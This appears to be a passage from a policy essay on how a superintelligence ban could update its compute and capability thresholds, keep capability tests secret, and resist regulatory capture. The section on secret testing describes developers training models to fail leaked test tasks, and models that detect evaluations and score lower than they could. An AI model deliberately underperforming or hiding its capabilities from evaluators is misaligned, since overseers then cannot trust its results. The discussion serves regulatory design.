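For about fifty years, the US Congress often delegated a power but let one or both of its chambers cancel individual decisions. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The law allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives overruled six out of 340, including Chadha's. It held no debate or recorded vote, and members did not have a printed copy of the resolution.

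The court held that overruling the decision was an act of lawmaking, so it had to pass both chambers and then go to the president. Two weeks later the court applied the same reasoning to vetoes by both chambers together. Justice White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with such vetoes. He feared that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or lose control of the agencies.

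An American version of clause 3 could keep the 90-day wait, because the court did not object to Congress giving itself time to react. But Congress would have to pass a law to reject a figure. If the president supported the commission and vetoed that law, 34 of the 100 senators could keep the new figure in place by blocking an override.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 works within this limit. Agencies must send Congress their new rules, and a resolution to overturn one gets a fast-track procedure in the Senate, where a minority can't block it by prolonging debate. In the act's first twenty years, Congress overturned only one rule out of tens of thousands, on workplace injuries, in 2001. It then overturned 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021, and more than a dozen in 2025. In almost every case, a new president signed the resolution to cancel a rule made under a predecessor from the other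 party. An AI threshold would therefore be fairly safe for most of a presidential term but vulnerable just after the presidency passed to the other party.

The act also stops an agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. If Congress rejected 5 × 10²⁶, companies could argue that 6 × 10²⁶ was substantially the same. The commission might then be stuck at 10²⁷ while training became more efficient every year. A superintelligence law should say that rejecting one figure doesn't stop the commission from proposing another on new evidence.

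### A new law for every change

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, complies with *Chadha* because any new definition of an advanced AI system needs an enacted joint resolution. But the bill's published text provides no expedited procedure for that resolution. Ending Senate debate on ordinary legislation usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could keep the old definition even if the president and the House both wanted the new one. A committee could also block the change without a vote by not acting on the proposal.

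The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, keeps the definitions under Congress's control but delegates many of the decisions that depend on them. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would advise Congress every year on updating this definition and two others, but Congress could ignore the advice. The Commerce Secretary could set thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk by regulation, without a vote in Congress. In these assessments, a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

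Private auditors would have even more freedom. Each would propose its own benchmarks and a method for updating them when it applied for a licence, and the director would have to revoke the licence if technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. Congress would therefore keep control of the compute figure, which determines who is covered, but the tests used to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough could change several times without Congress noticing.

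The draft does make Congress revisit the whole arrangement, because the Commerce Secretary's power to make regulations would expire after three years, and so would the transparency duties unless Congress renewed them. In a ban, it would be safer to put an expiry date on the power to change the annex than on the prohibition itself. If the power lapsed, the annex's last figures would stay in force, though they would slowly become laxer.

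### California's legislature keeps the pen

California has become less willing to delegate its definitions. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue yearly regulations updating the definition of the models it covered, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Its successor, SB 53, at first let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The bill's supporters removed this power to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The final law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. The legislature must approve any update, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

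The department must consider the definitions of a frontier model (again more than 10²⁶ operations), a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it should prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. It should also match any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. These are good criteria for fair notice. But "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of development, so the department may well recommend a higher threshold as training runs grow, whereas a commission enforcing a ban would usually have to recommend a lower one.

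The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and in August the State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. It is too early to say whether legislators will follow the advice. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation doubts that the department can be sure of convincing them and expects the threshold to need repeated updates.

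In November 2026 the governor's expert panel proposed much stronger powers for the state. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators refused to let the attorney general adjust a definition in 2025, and they must now decide whether to let officials shut down a company's main product. There is some logic in allowing shutdown orders but not changes to the definition, because a shutdown order affects one company in an emergency, while a definition applies to everybody until someone changes it.

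### Vetoes in Britain and the EU

Most British regulations are statutory instruments. Under the negative procedure, either House of Parliament can usually annul one within 40 days of receiving it. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses normally have to approve it. Members can't amend an instrument under either procedure, so a member who thinks a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP should be 4 × 10²⁶ must accept or reject the instrument as written.

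The House of Commons last rejected a statutory instrument in 1979, over the price of paraffin. Parliament rejected about one in ten thousand between 1950 and the mid-2010s, according to the Hansard Society, a research charity. A change to the annex that set a disputed AI limit would presumably be more likely to be rejected, because most instruments are uncontroversial. But the government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so it can often avoid a debate on annulling an instrument.

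The House of Lords is less obedient to the government, but it is unelected. In October 2015 it voted to delay regulations that cut tax credits for low-paid workers, and the government abandoned the cuts a month later. Ministers also ordered a review of the Lords' powers, which recommended removing their veto over regulations. The government didn't adopt the recommendation, but the threat gave the Lords a reason to use their veto sparingly.

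ControlAI's May draft of the UK bill applies the negative procedure wherever it doesn't specify another, so that procedure covers both the test thresholds and the maximum fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions. The Home Secretary would need an affirmative vote in Parliament to add a precursor skill and another to remove it, because British ministers normally have to revoke regulations by the procedure used to make them. The minister could impose controls on a compute supplier by sending a notice that puts it on the official register, but would need an affirmative vote to loosen those controls by removing it.

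In the EU, Article 97 of the AI Act lets the European Parliament or the Council object to a new threshold. An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all members, including those who are absent. In July 2022, an objection to a delegated act that labelled some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments failed by 278 votes to 328. It needed 353 votes, so it would have failed even if nobody had voted against it.

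Such objections have been rare among the well over a thousand delegated acts since 2009, but a few have concerned lists quite like an AI annex. The European Commission lists countries whose weak controls on money laundering pose a risk to the EU. In 2017 Parliament twice rejected a version it considered too short. In March 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a longer one, which named 23 places including Saudi Arabia and four US territories, after Saudi Arabia and the United States had lobbied against it. The Council complained that the process had not been transparent. The Commission published a new method and adopted another list only in May 2020. A government with a large AI company could use its veto in much the same way.

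Parliament and the Council can also revoke the Commission's power, though neither seems ever to have done so. The threat may make the Commission more attentive to complaints that fall short of a formal objection. But revocation works badly when the complaint is that the figure is too lax, because existing delegated acts stay in force and the lax figure would remain until lawmakers passed a new one themselves.

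### Does silence count as consent?

Defenders of a veto can argue that it keeps the annex legitimate. Voters elected the legislature, and the legislature chose to delegate. Its members can stop any figure they dislike, so they share responsibility for any they let stand.

This is persuasive only if members know what they are accepting. The House overruled six immigration decisions in 1975 without a printed text, and a compute figure is harder to understand than a deportation. If the British Parliament raises no objection for forty days, its members may agree with the minister, or none of them may have opened the document. Counting vetoes does little to show whether members are paying attention. A commission that expects opposition will soften its proposal before publishing it, so an effective veto could go unused for decades, as could one that everyone has forgotten.

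Drafts that changed after legislators complained would be better evidence of legislative control. To produce such evidence, the law could require the commission to send each draft to a legislative committee, which would publish its opinion within 30 days, and then to answer the committee's objections. The legislature would also have to vote on annulling a figure if a tenth of its members asked. The committee would need its own technical staff. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this sort of work but stopped funding it in 1995. With these additions, if the legislature didn't object to a figure, that would at least mean that an elected member had looked at it and few colleagues wanted to contest it.

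### When approval freezes the annex

Requiring a vote of approval removes the doubt about consent, but then inaction keeps the old figure in force. Suppose the commission recommends a lower compute limit every year and the legislature has a one-in-four chance of passing it each time. The average wait is four years. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will have fallen by a factor of

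3⁴ = 81

by then. Reason Foundation uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, but even at that rate the requirement would fall by a factor of eight.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 tries to deal with this by collecting more evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. That is reasonable for a transparency law, but under a ban, waiting for better evidence also means enforcing a figure that grows laxer in the meantime.

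The legislature could reduce this danger by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 60 days of each proposal. A majority could still refuse to update the annex, but it would have to do so publicly, and a committee could not block the proposal by keeping it from a vote. The REINS Act, which the US House has passed several times but the Senate never has, would require Congress to approve every major federal regulation and would speed up the vote. Even a guaranteed vote would do little for AI if members voted no to postpone every difficult decision until after an election.

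It would be better to require approval only for relaxations. A tightening would take effect unless the legislature annulled it, so inaction would favour the stricter figure, as it does for the suppliers on the British register. Companies could fairly object that a figure that no elected official had voted for might close down their main project. They would have a stronger case in the United States, where a president who supported the commission could veto an annulment and 34 senators could sustain the veto. The answer is to make the largest tightenings temporary, so that the commission could act quickly but would need the legislature's support to keep the new figure.

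### A danger discovered in August

This arrangement is hardest to maintain when the legislature isn't sitting. Suppose it is in recess until 7 September. On 3 August the commission learns that a new training method could produce a system covered by clause 1 with only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One company is already using the method and expects to finish a run of that size on 20 August.

Under clause 3, a lower figure published that day would take effect on 1 November. Requiring prior approval would not help either, because nobody could vote before 7 September. California had a milder version of this problem in 2026. Its panel proposed the shutdown power on 18 November, but legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

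One possible solution is to let rules take effect at once but lapse unless the legislature approves them by a deadline. Britain used this procedure for its first Covid lockdown. Parliament rose early for Easter on 25 March 2020, and the next day the health secretary made regulations that restricted when people in England could leave home. They would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them, but the 28 days didn't include the recess. The Commons first debated the regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect, and by then the government had already amended them.

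In the August case, the same rule would start counting on 7 September and stop on 5 October, so the emergency limit could last nine weeks without a vote. A government that liked the limit could extend it with a longer recess. Counting calendar days avoids this, but then a 30-day limit would lapse on 2 September, before the legislature returned. The law therefore has to bring the legislature back. In Britain only ministers can ask the Speaker to recall the Commons during a recess, so the statute would have to let the commission trigger a recall.

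> **Clause 3B.** (1) If the commission has strong evidence that somebody may build a system covered by clause 1 before a change under clause 3 could take effect, eight of its members may tighten the annex immediately. (2) The legislature must meet within 14 days to vote on the change. (3) The change lapses after 30 days unless the legislature approves it, and the commission may not repeat it without new evidence. (4) Until the legislature approves the change, the commission may order a developer to comply with it, but nobody commits a crime by exceeding the new figure.

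The commission could stop the August run on the day it learned of the danger, and legislators would have to vote by 17 August. If they rejected the change, the company could continue the run. They might be wrong, but an elected body would have made the decision after seeing the commission's reasons. The clause would also need an exception for a legislature that could not meet because an AI system had disabled its communications or transport. Otherwise, the temporary limit would lapse because of the danger it was meant to prevent. A court could extend the limit until legislators were able to vote.

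The emergency direction in ControlAI's draft is faster and simpler, but it gives Parliament much less control. The Home Secretary could stop the run immediately, whether or not Parliament was sitting, and could keep renewing the direction without a vote. Adding a confirming vote would slow the process very little. The present government might not want the power in any form, since it has rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

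## Publishing thresholds or keeping them secret

Legislators can reject a new threshold only if they can read it. But a developer who can read the whole annex, including the tasks in the capability evaluation, can prepare a model for the test. People who argue about "secret thresholds" often conflate four things that a commission could publish or withhold separately.

| | In the invented statute | What a developer could do with it |
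|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outcome | A system that can defeat human authorities | Learn what the law is for |
| Threshold | 50 points out of 100 | Aim for 49 |
| Test items | The tasks that testers set, such as breaking into a practice telephone network | Train the model to fail those tasks |
| Findings about one system | A report that the model completed 112 of 200 tasks, and which ones | Correct the model, or hide the abilities that gave it away |

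### Why the limit has to be public

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the best-known argument against secret law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king who wrote a legal code, judged his subjects by it and kept it a state secret. Fuller thought the king had failed to make law, because law is meant to guide conduct and nobody can follow a rule they cannot read. He accepted that few people read most laws, but thought publication still mattered because many people copy the few who read them, and because citizens can then criticise the law and check whether officials follow it.

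The EU's rules on cabin baggage resembled Fuller's story. A 2002 regulation publicly banned bludgeons from aircraft, including baseball clubs "or similar instruments". In 2003 the European Commission added detailed measures in an annex that it never published. Two years later, security staff in Vienna stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he was carrying tennis racquets. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the plane.

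The European Court of Justice's *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) held that the unpublished annex on articles banned from aeroplanes could not impose obligations on individuals. According to the court's press release, *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), the judges could not say whether the annex had changed the list. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the court, had wanted it to declare the whole regulation non-existent (European Court of Justice, 2008).

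The ruling leaves some room for secret tests. The 2002 regulation let officials keep certain measures secret, including acceptance tests for security equipment, but not the list of banned articles. Under an EU law on superintelligence, officials would therefore have to publish the 50-point limit, but could probably keep the tasks secret if the law expressly allowed it. The comparison is imperfect because a secret test for a baggage scanner determines whether an airport may use the machine, while a secret test for an AI model could help determine whether its developer goes to prison.

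### Why the test may have to be secret

Developers usually want high scores. Questions from public tests often end up in the data used to train models, which can then repeat the answers without having the skill being tested. Researchers call this contamination and have found that some models do noticeably worse on new questions of similar difficulty.

Under a ban, developers would want low scores, and a leaked test would help them in a different way. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks and a model can complete 60% of them. The developer obtains 40 of the tasks and trains the model to fail exactly those. It now completes

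0.6 × 160 = 96 tasks,

so it scores 48 and appears to be within the limit, although it is as good at hacking as before.

Researchers have also found that recent models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some write in their reasoning that they are being tested. A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test may score lower than it could, even if its developer did not intend this. Keeping the tasks secret helps less here, because a model may identify a test it has never seen by its style.

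People could also learn something dangerous from a published task. For example, a task that sets out which weaknesses bring down a telephone network would be useful to anyone planning to attack one.

The commission can publish the limit of 50 because keeping the tasks secret already makes it risky for a developer to aim for 49. A model with a 49% chance of completing each of 200 tasks, independently of the others, will score above 50 about 36% of the time by luck. To keep that risk below 1%, a developer would have to aim for about 42, which gives the commission a safety margin. A lawful model can also exceed the limit by luck, so a score of 52 should lead to a longer test and not straight to a prosecution.

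### Nuclear plants: secrets shared with the operators

American nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", an imagined attack that determines what guards, barriers and alarms they need. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* publicly describes the attackers in general terms as well trained, willing to die, helped by an insider and armed with automatic weapons. They may attack in several groups, and the plant must also prepare for bombs in trucks or boats and for a cyberattack. The public text does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

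More specific details are in restricted documents, which operators with clearance can read. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described these documents in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) as guidance that is "not legally enforceable". It can revise the technical details quickly after a threat review, without changing the public rule, as long as the revisions stay within that rule's wording. But the public text seems to fit a plant prepared for five attackers as well as one prepared for fifty, so the restricted details presumably matter a good deal when inspectors judge a plant's defences.

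In April 2003 the NRC tightened its definition of the threat through unpublished orders, which critics called secret rulemaking. The Center for Effective Government's *Nuclear Commission Avoids Accountability in Secret Rule Change* set out the argument that the orders were in effect a new regulation, so the public should have had a say. Public Citizen, a campaign group that sued, says the case became moot when the NRC agreed to a public rulemaking.

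That process drew 919 comments. Several people wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC disagreed, noting that one official report had counted four separate hijackings instead of a single attack by 19 people. It did not reveal its own number, so the public could argue about the figure but never learn the result. Even the industry was uneasy, and asked the NRC to make the restricted documents formally part of the rule so that companies would have a say in later changes. The NRC refused, partly because this might have forced it to disclose them.

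The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), but by then the dispute was about whether plants had to defend against attacks from the air, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the secrecy was lawful.

The nuclear example is also a limited precedent for AI. A plant's operator and the regulator both want to keep attackers out, so the regulator can trust the operator with the details. But the developer of an AI system must not see the tasks used to test it.

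### Chemical plants: secrets kept from the companies

A former US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists is closer to the AI case, because it kept its method secret from the companies it regulated. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), a plant had to complete a survey if it held at least the published quantity of a listed chemical. For some chemical weapons agents, that quantity was 100 grams in total. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme in its later years, said the list included more than 300 chemicals.

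Officials used the survey to decide whether a plant was high risk, and sorted high-risk plants into four tiers with different security duties. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology* describes much of the method as "sensitive and/or classified". A plant manager could tell from the public list whether to report, but could not fully check why the plant was in tier 2 rather than tier 3.

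This made mistakes hard for outsiders to find. PharmTech reported that in 2011 the Department of Homeland Security noticed anomalies in one of its risk tools, replaced some of the data and revised the tiers of several plants. The department said no plant would move to a higher tier and many would move down or leave the programme. Some companies had therefore probably paid for security they did not need, because of an error they could not have discovered themselves.

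By 2013 officials had assigned about 3,500 plants to tiers, but the GAO found that they had not fully assessed their method for doing so. Outside experts reviewed the method that year, and a new one followed in 2016. The new method brought in some plants the old one had left out and released others. The public part also had problems. In a later audit, the GAO estimated that 44% of plants with a toxic release threat had misreported a distance used in the assessment.

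The audits show that outsiders can find and publish faults in a secret method without revealing it. But the expert review came six years after the programme began, which would be far too late for AI. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

### Confidential testing in the two bills

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill would put any thresholds in public regulations but keep the tests secret. An inspector could test a company's model without letting the company watch or record, except where the inspector needed technical help. The inspector could also forbid the company from keeping the test's design, content or detailed results. An engineer who saved a copy without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

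The minister may disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions", and must make sure that nobody can work out the test from them. This protects the tests well but fits badly with other parts of the draft. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, it must consider any failure to act on test results. Yet the developer may never have seen the detailed results, and the minister doesn't even have to share the conclusions. An emergency direction must state the evidence behind it, but if that evidence comes from a confidential test, the company might learn only, for example, that its model was too good at manipulating people.

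The draft provides no appeal to a tribunal. A company could ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges would mostly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the tasks were well chosen. The draft gives Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee access to the government's full preparedness plans, which are otherwise largely secret. Its drafters could extend that access to the tests.

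S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, can keep testing secret more easily because it has no pass mark. Its text on the U.S. Congress website provides for "standardized and classified testing" and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would get a formal report identifying the risks and the safety measures. Developers would have to take part in testing but not to pass it, so a secret result couldn't put them in breach of the law, although it could influence what Congress did next.

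### A public limit with a secret test

A ban needs both a clear limit and a test that developers cannot rehearse. The following clause would add a compromise to the invented statute.

> **Clause 2A.** (1) The commission shall publish every threshold, an explanation of what each test measures and how testers score it, and a set of practice tasks. (2) It may keep the other tasks secret. (3) It shall tell the developer the score, the margin of error and the kinds of task the system completed. (4) The developer may ask an independent tribunal with its own technical experts to inspect the tasks and order a new test. (5) Nobody commits an offence on the basis of a score from secret tasks until the commission has told them the result.

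Suppose a model completes 112 of 200 secret hacking tasks, so it scores 56. The company objects that its model is good at network maintenance, not at attacks. It cannot prove this from the score alone. The tribunal's experts read the tasks and find 30 that need only ordinary maintenance skills, all of which the model completed. Without them, the score is

(112 − 30) ÷ (200 − 30) = 48%,

which is below the limit. Bad tasks are a real possibility, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. The tribunal would therefore have to read individual tasks, because a description of the test's general design would not reveal this kind of mistake.

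Paragraph (5) answers most of Fuller's objection. A developer can't calculate the secret score in advance, but the law punishes only what the developer does after learning the score. The practice tasks also give some warning, though a developer could use them to train a model to do badly on anything similar. If a model did much worse on the practice tasks than on the secret ones, the commission would have a reason to investigate.

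The compromise would be slow if every company went to the tribunal. The order to stop training should stay in force while the tribunal considers the case, and the tribunal should have to rule quickly, perhaps within 30 days. A company with a harmless model would lose a month, a real but bearable loss.

### Could a defendant contest the score?

If the company keeps training after the commission reports a score of 56, its engineers may face a criminal trial. They would want to challenge the test, and the prosecution would want to keep the tasks secret.

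The chemical programme had a procedure for handling restricted information in court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), the government could ask a judge to let it black out the information, replace it with a summary, or admit the facts the information would tend to prove. The judge examined the original in private and agreed only if the substitute was enough for the defendant "to prepare a defense". The court then sealed the full text for any appeal. But that procedure was for enforcing security rules on chemical plants, while a ban on superintelligence might carry a life sentence.

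A summary would often be too little. Nobody could have found the 30 maintenance tasks from a statement that the model had completed 112 out of 200. In civil cases that involve secret evidence, Britain sometimes uses a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the evidence on behalf of a person who may not. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about terrorism suspects held without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that the suspects still needed to know enough about the allegations to instruct such a lawyer effectively. For an AI test, the defence would also need a cleared engineer and permission to run the model again.

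In most cases the prosecution could give the defence the tasks and stop using them for future tests. If each task cost £5,000 to write, replacing all 200 would cost £1 million, which is not much in a trial that could end in a life sentence. The commission should therefore keep a reserve of unused tasks. It should also have to preserve the tasks, the model's answers and the exact version of the model it tested, since nobody can check a score without them.

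Some tasks would remain too dangerous to disclose, such as one based on an unfixed weakness in the real telephone network. The judge could let the prosecution leave these out and rely on the rest. If the remaining evidence could not support a fair trial, the prosecution would have to drop the charge, but the commission could still keep the model switched off.

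## Expertise, capture and the legitimacy of a standing commission

When a commission keeps its tests secret, outsiders have to trust the people who write them, including any who have worked for AI companies or campaigned for the ban.

### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Licensing an occupation, for example, keeps newcomers out and lets existing practitioners charge more. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with that idea.

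A company hoping to build superintelligence would want looser rules, unlike Stigler's licensed trades, which wanted more of them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the weakening of rules at an industry's urging "corrosive capture". They set a high standard of proof for any kind of capture. A critic must give an account of the public interest that can be disproved, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

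Proving regulatory capture takes more than showing that an industry had a motive. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only what one lawyer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard for proving capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that even their best American example, the board that used to restrict competition between airlines, falls short on proof of the industry's part in it.

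If the commission doubled its compute limit after months of meetings with AI companies, it would look captured, but the companies might have been right. The researchers who advised the EU to raise its threshold tenfold had their own reasons, and many companies would have welcomed the change. If the commission had to publish its estimate of the danger, outsiders could judge such a case much better by checking whether the new limit followed from it.

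The three-part standard also tends to miss neglect. When a figure becomes outdated, the ban loosens without anyone making a decision, so a critic would struggle to point to a change in policy.

Carpenter and Moss add that capture is a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public is still better off than with no regulation, so finding some capture is not a reason to abolish the regulator. This is less reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, because a weakened limit can be as ineffective as none. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP will not stop it.

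### Companies, campaigners and ministers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. The paper also observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant companies for expertise, though these companies have their own interests. Those companies own the most capable models, the records of how they trained them and much of the computing power needed to study them. They also employ many of the best researchers, at salaries that few public bodies could match.

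A commission with independent members can still depend on developers for evidence. The forty members of the United Nations scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but bases its own claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers or people close to them. A ban could make outsiders even more dependent on developers, because academics could not lawfully build the systems whose danger they had to estimate.

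Advocates of a ban could capture the commission too. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists may value safety more than the public does and bend regulation accordingly. A body that enforces a ban on superintelligence will attract people who fear the technology. They might set a limit far below anything the evidence supports, or refuse every exemption. Others may want a strict limit for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway a central regulator. A translators' association, for example, could support a low compute limit to protect its members' jobs but cite only the risk of human extinction in public.

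Ministers can improperly influence a commission as effectively as regulated companies can, although the usual definition of capture excludes ministers because they aren't the ones being regulated. They can appoint people who agree with them, dismiss people who don't, or understaff the commission. A minister who badly wants an AI company to invest in the country may push the commission to favour the company even if the company never lobbies.

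### What the evidence on AI shows

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on AI policy, mainly in the United States. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

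The interviewees most often named agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by advocacy such as private meetings and lobbying (13), influence over academics (10), control of information (9), and influence over the media and the high status of AI executives (7 each). Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One interviewee mentioned attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act. Most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

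Agenda-setting includes influence over how regulators measure safety. A company that gets its preferred hacking test into the annex may not need to lobby over the pass mark. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds" and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A commission of engineers should handle technical arguments better than a legislature would, but a technical annex also makes much more of the debate technical, which companies prefer.

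The sample was small and not random, and the counts show what experts noticed or feared, not how often attempts at influence succeeded. Lobbying figures give some idea of its scale. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, when the total was more than double the previous year's.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) classified the ways of influencing regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were efforts to shape public debate and to avoid or reinterpret existing laws. The researchers want the public to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Their standard is much looser than Carpenter and Moss's, since it counts disputed readings of copyright and privacy law. They also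 report that a new political fundraising group, whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that suit the industry.

The evidence on staff moving between government and industry is mostly individual cases. Both papers cite Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he then lobbied for a provision of the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. Their interviewees disagreed about whether such moves already mattered much, but several expected more once rules took effect. An annex would make such moves more tempting, because a former commissioner would know exactly how the commission arrives at its figures.

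### Three bodies of experts

The EU's scientific panel on AI has rules meant to keep companies out. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), bar members from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The draft rules had required members to have no conflicts of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

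The narrower rule allows people with useful backgrounds to serve. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists members including Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A rule strict enough to exclude all three would probably have reduced the panel's expertise more than it increased its independence. Industry takes part in a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

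The panel can send alerts about dangerous models, but it cannot question a company directly. A third of its members must first authorise a request for information, and the AI Office may refuse to pass it on, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel is too new to judge. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

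The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has a much longer record. The Home Secretary appoints its members and must consult it before changing the lists of controlled drugs, but may reject its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the group with the lightest penalties. The government moved it up to class B in January 2009. The next month the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and the government refused.

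In October 2009 the council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the government's decision on cannabis. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members resigned within a fortnight. The following March the government published principles to protect advisers' academic freedom and have ministers explain publicly why they had rejected advice. Ministers still reject advice, as in 2023, when the government put nitrous oxide on the drug lists against the council's recommendation.

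The Montreal Protocol's technology panel and its specialist committees bring industry inside. Their members include employees of companies that make or use the chemicals under review. The committee on halons, gases that put out fires but damage the ozone layer, drew on people from the fire-protection business and the armed forces. They knew that users released much of the gas in tests, training and leaks, where they could cut it fairly easily. Industrialised countries stopped producing halons in 1994, apart from narrow exceptions, two years before the main CFCs.

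| | EU scientific panel | UK drugs council | Montreal Protocol technology panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The European Commission, for renewable two-year terms, with at most three members per country | The Home Secretary | Member governments appoint the panel; committee chairs choose most committee members |
| Conflicts of interest | No compromising job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations | Members declare their interests | Industry employees may serve but must declare their interests |
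| Power | Advises and sends alerts | The minister must consult it but can reject its advice | Presents technical options but does not recommend policy |
| Record | Appointed in June 2026 | Ministers have often followed its advice, but rejected it on cannabis, ecstasy and nitrous oxide | Helped governments to tighten controls; harder disputes over methyl bromide |

Industry experts were useful on halons partly because their interests differed. Companies that sold substitutes gained from a quick phase-out, and users could contradict a manufacturer who exaggerated the difficulty of switching. On methyl bromide, a pesticide, the growers who would lose from a ban also knew their crops best, which made it harder to check their claims to have no alternative.

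AI looks more like the case of methyl bromide, because nobody sells a substitute for superintelligence and all the leading developers would benefit from a higher limit. But the developers compete with each other, so one company's engineers may be willing to explain how a rival could hide a training run. The commission could therefore take evidence from company engineers without giving them a vote on the limit.

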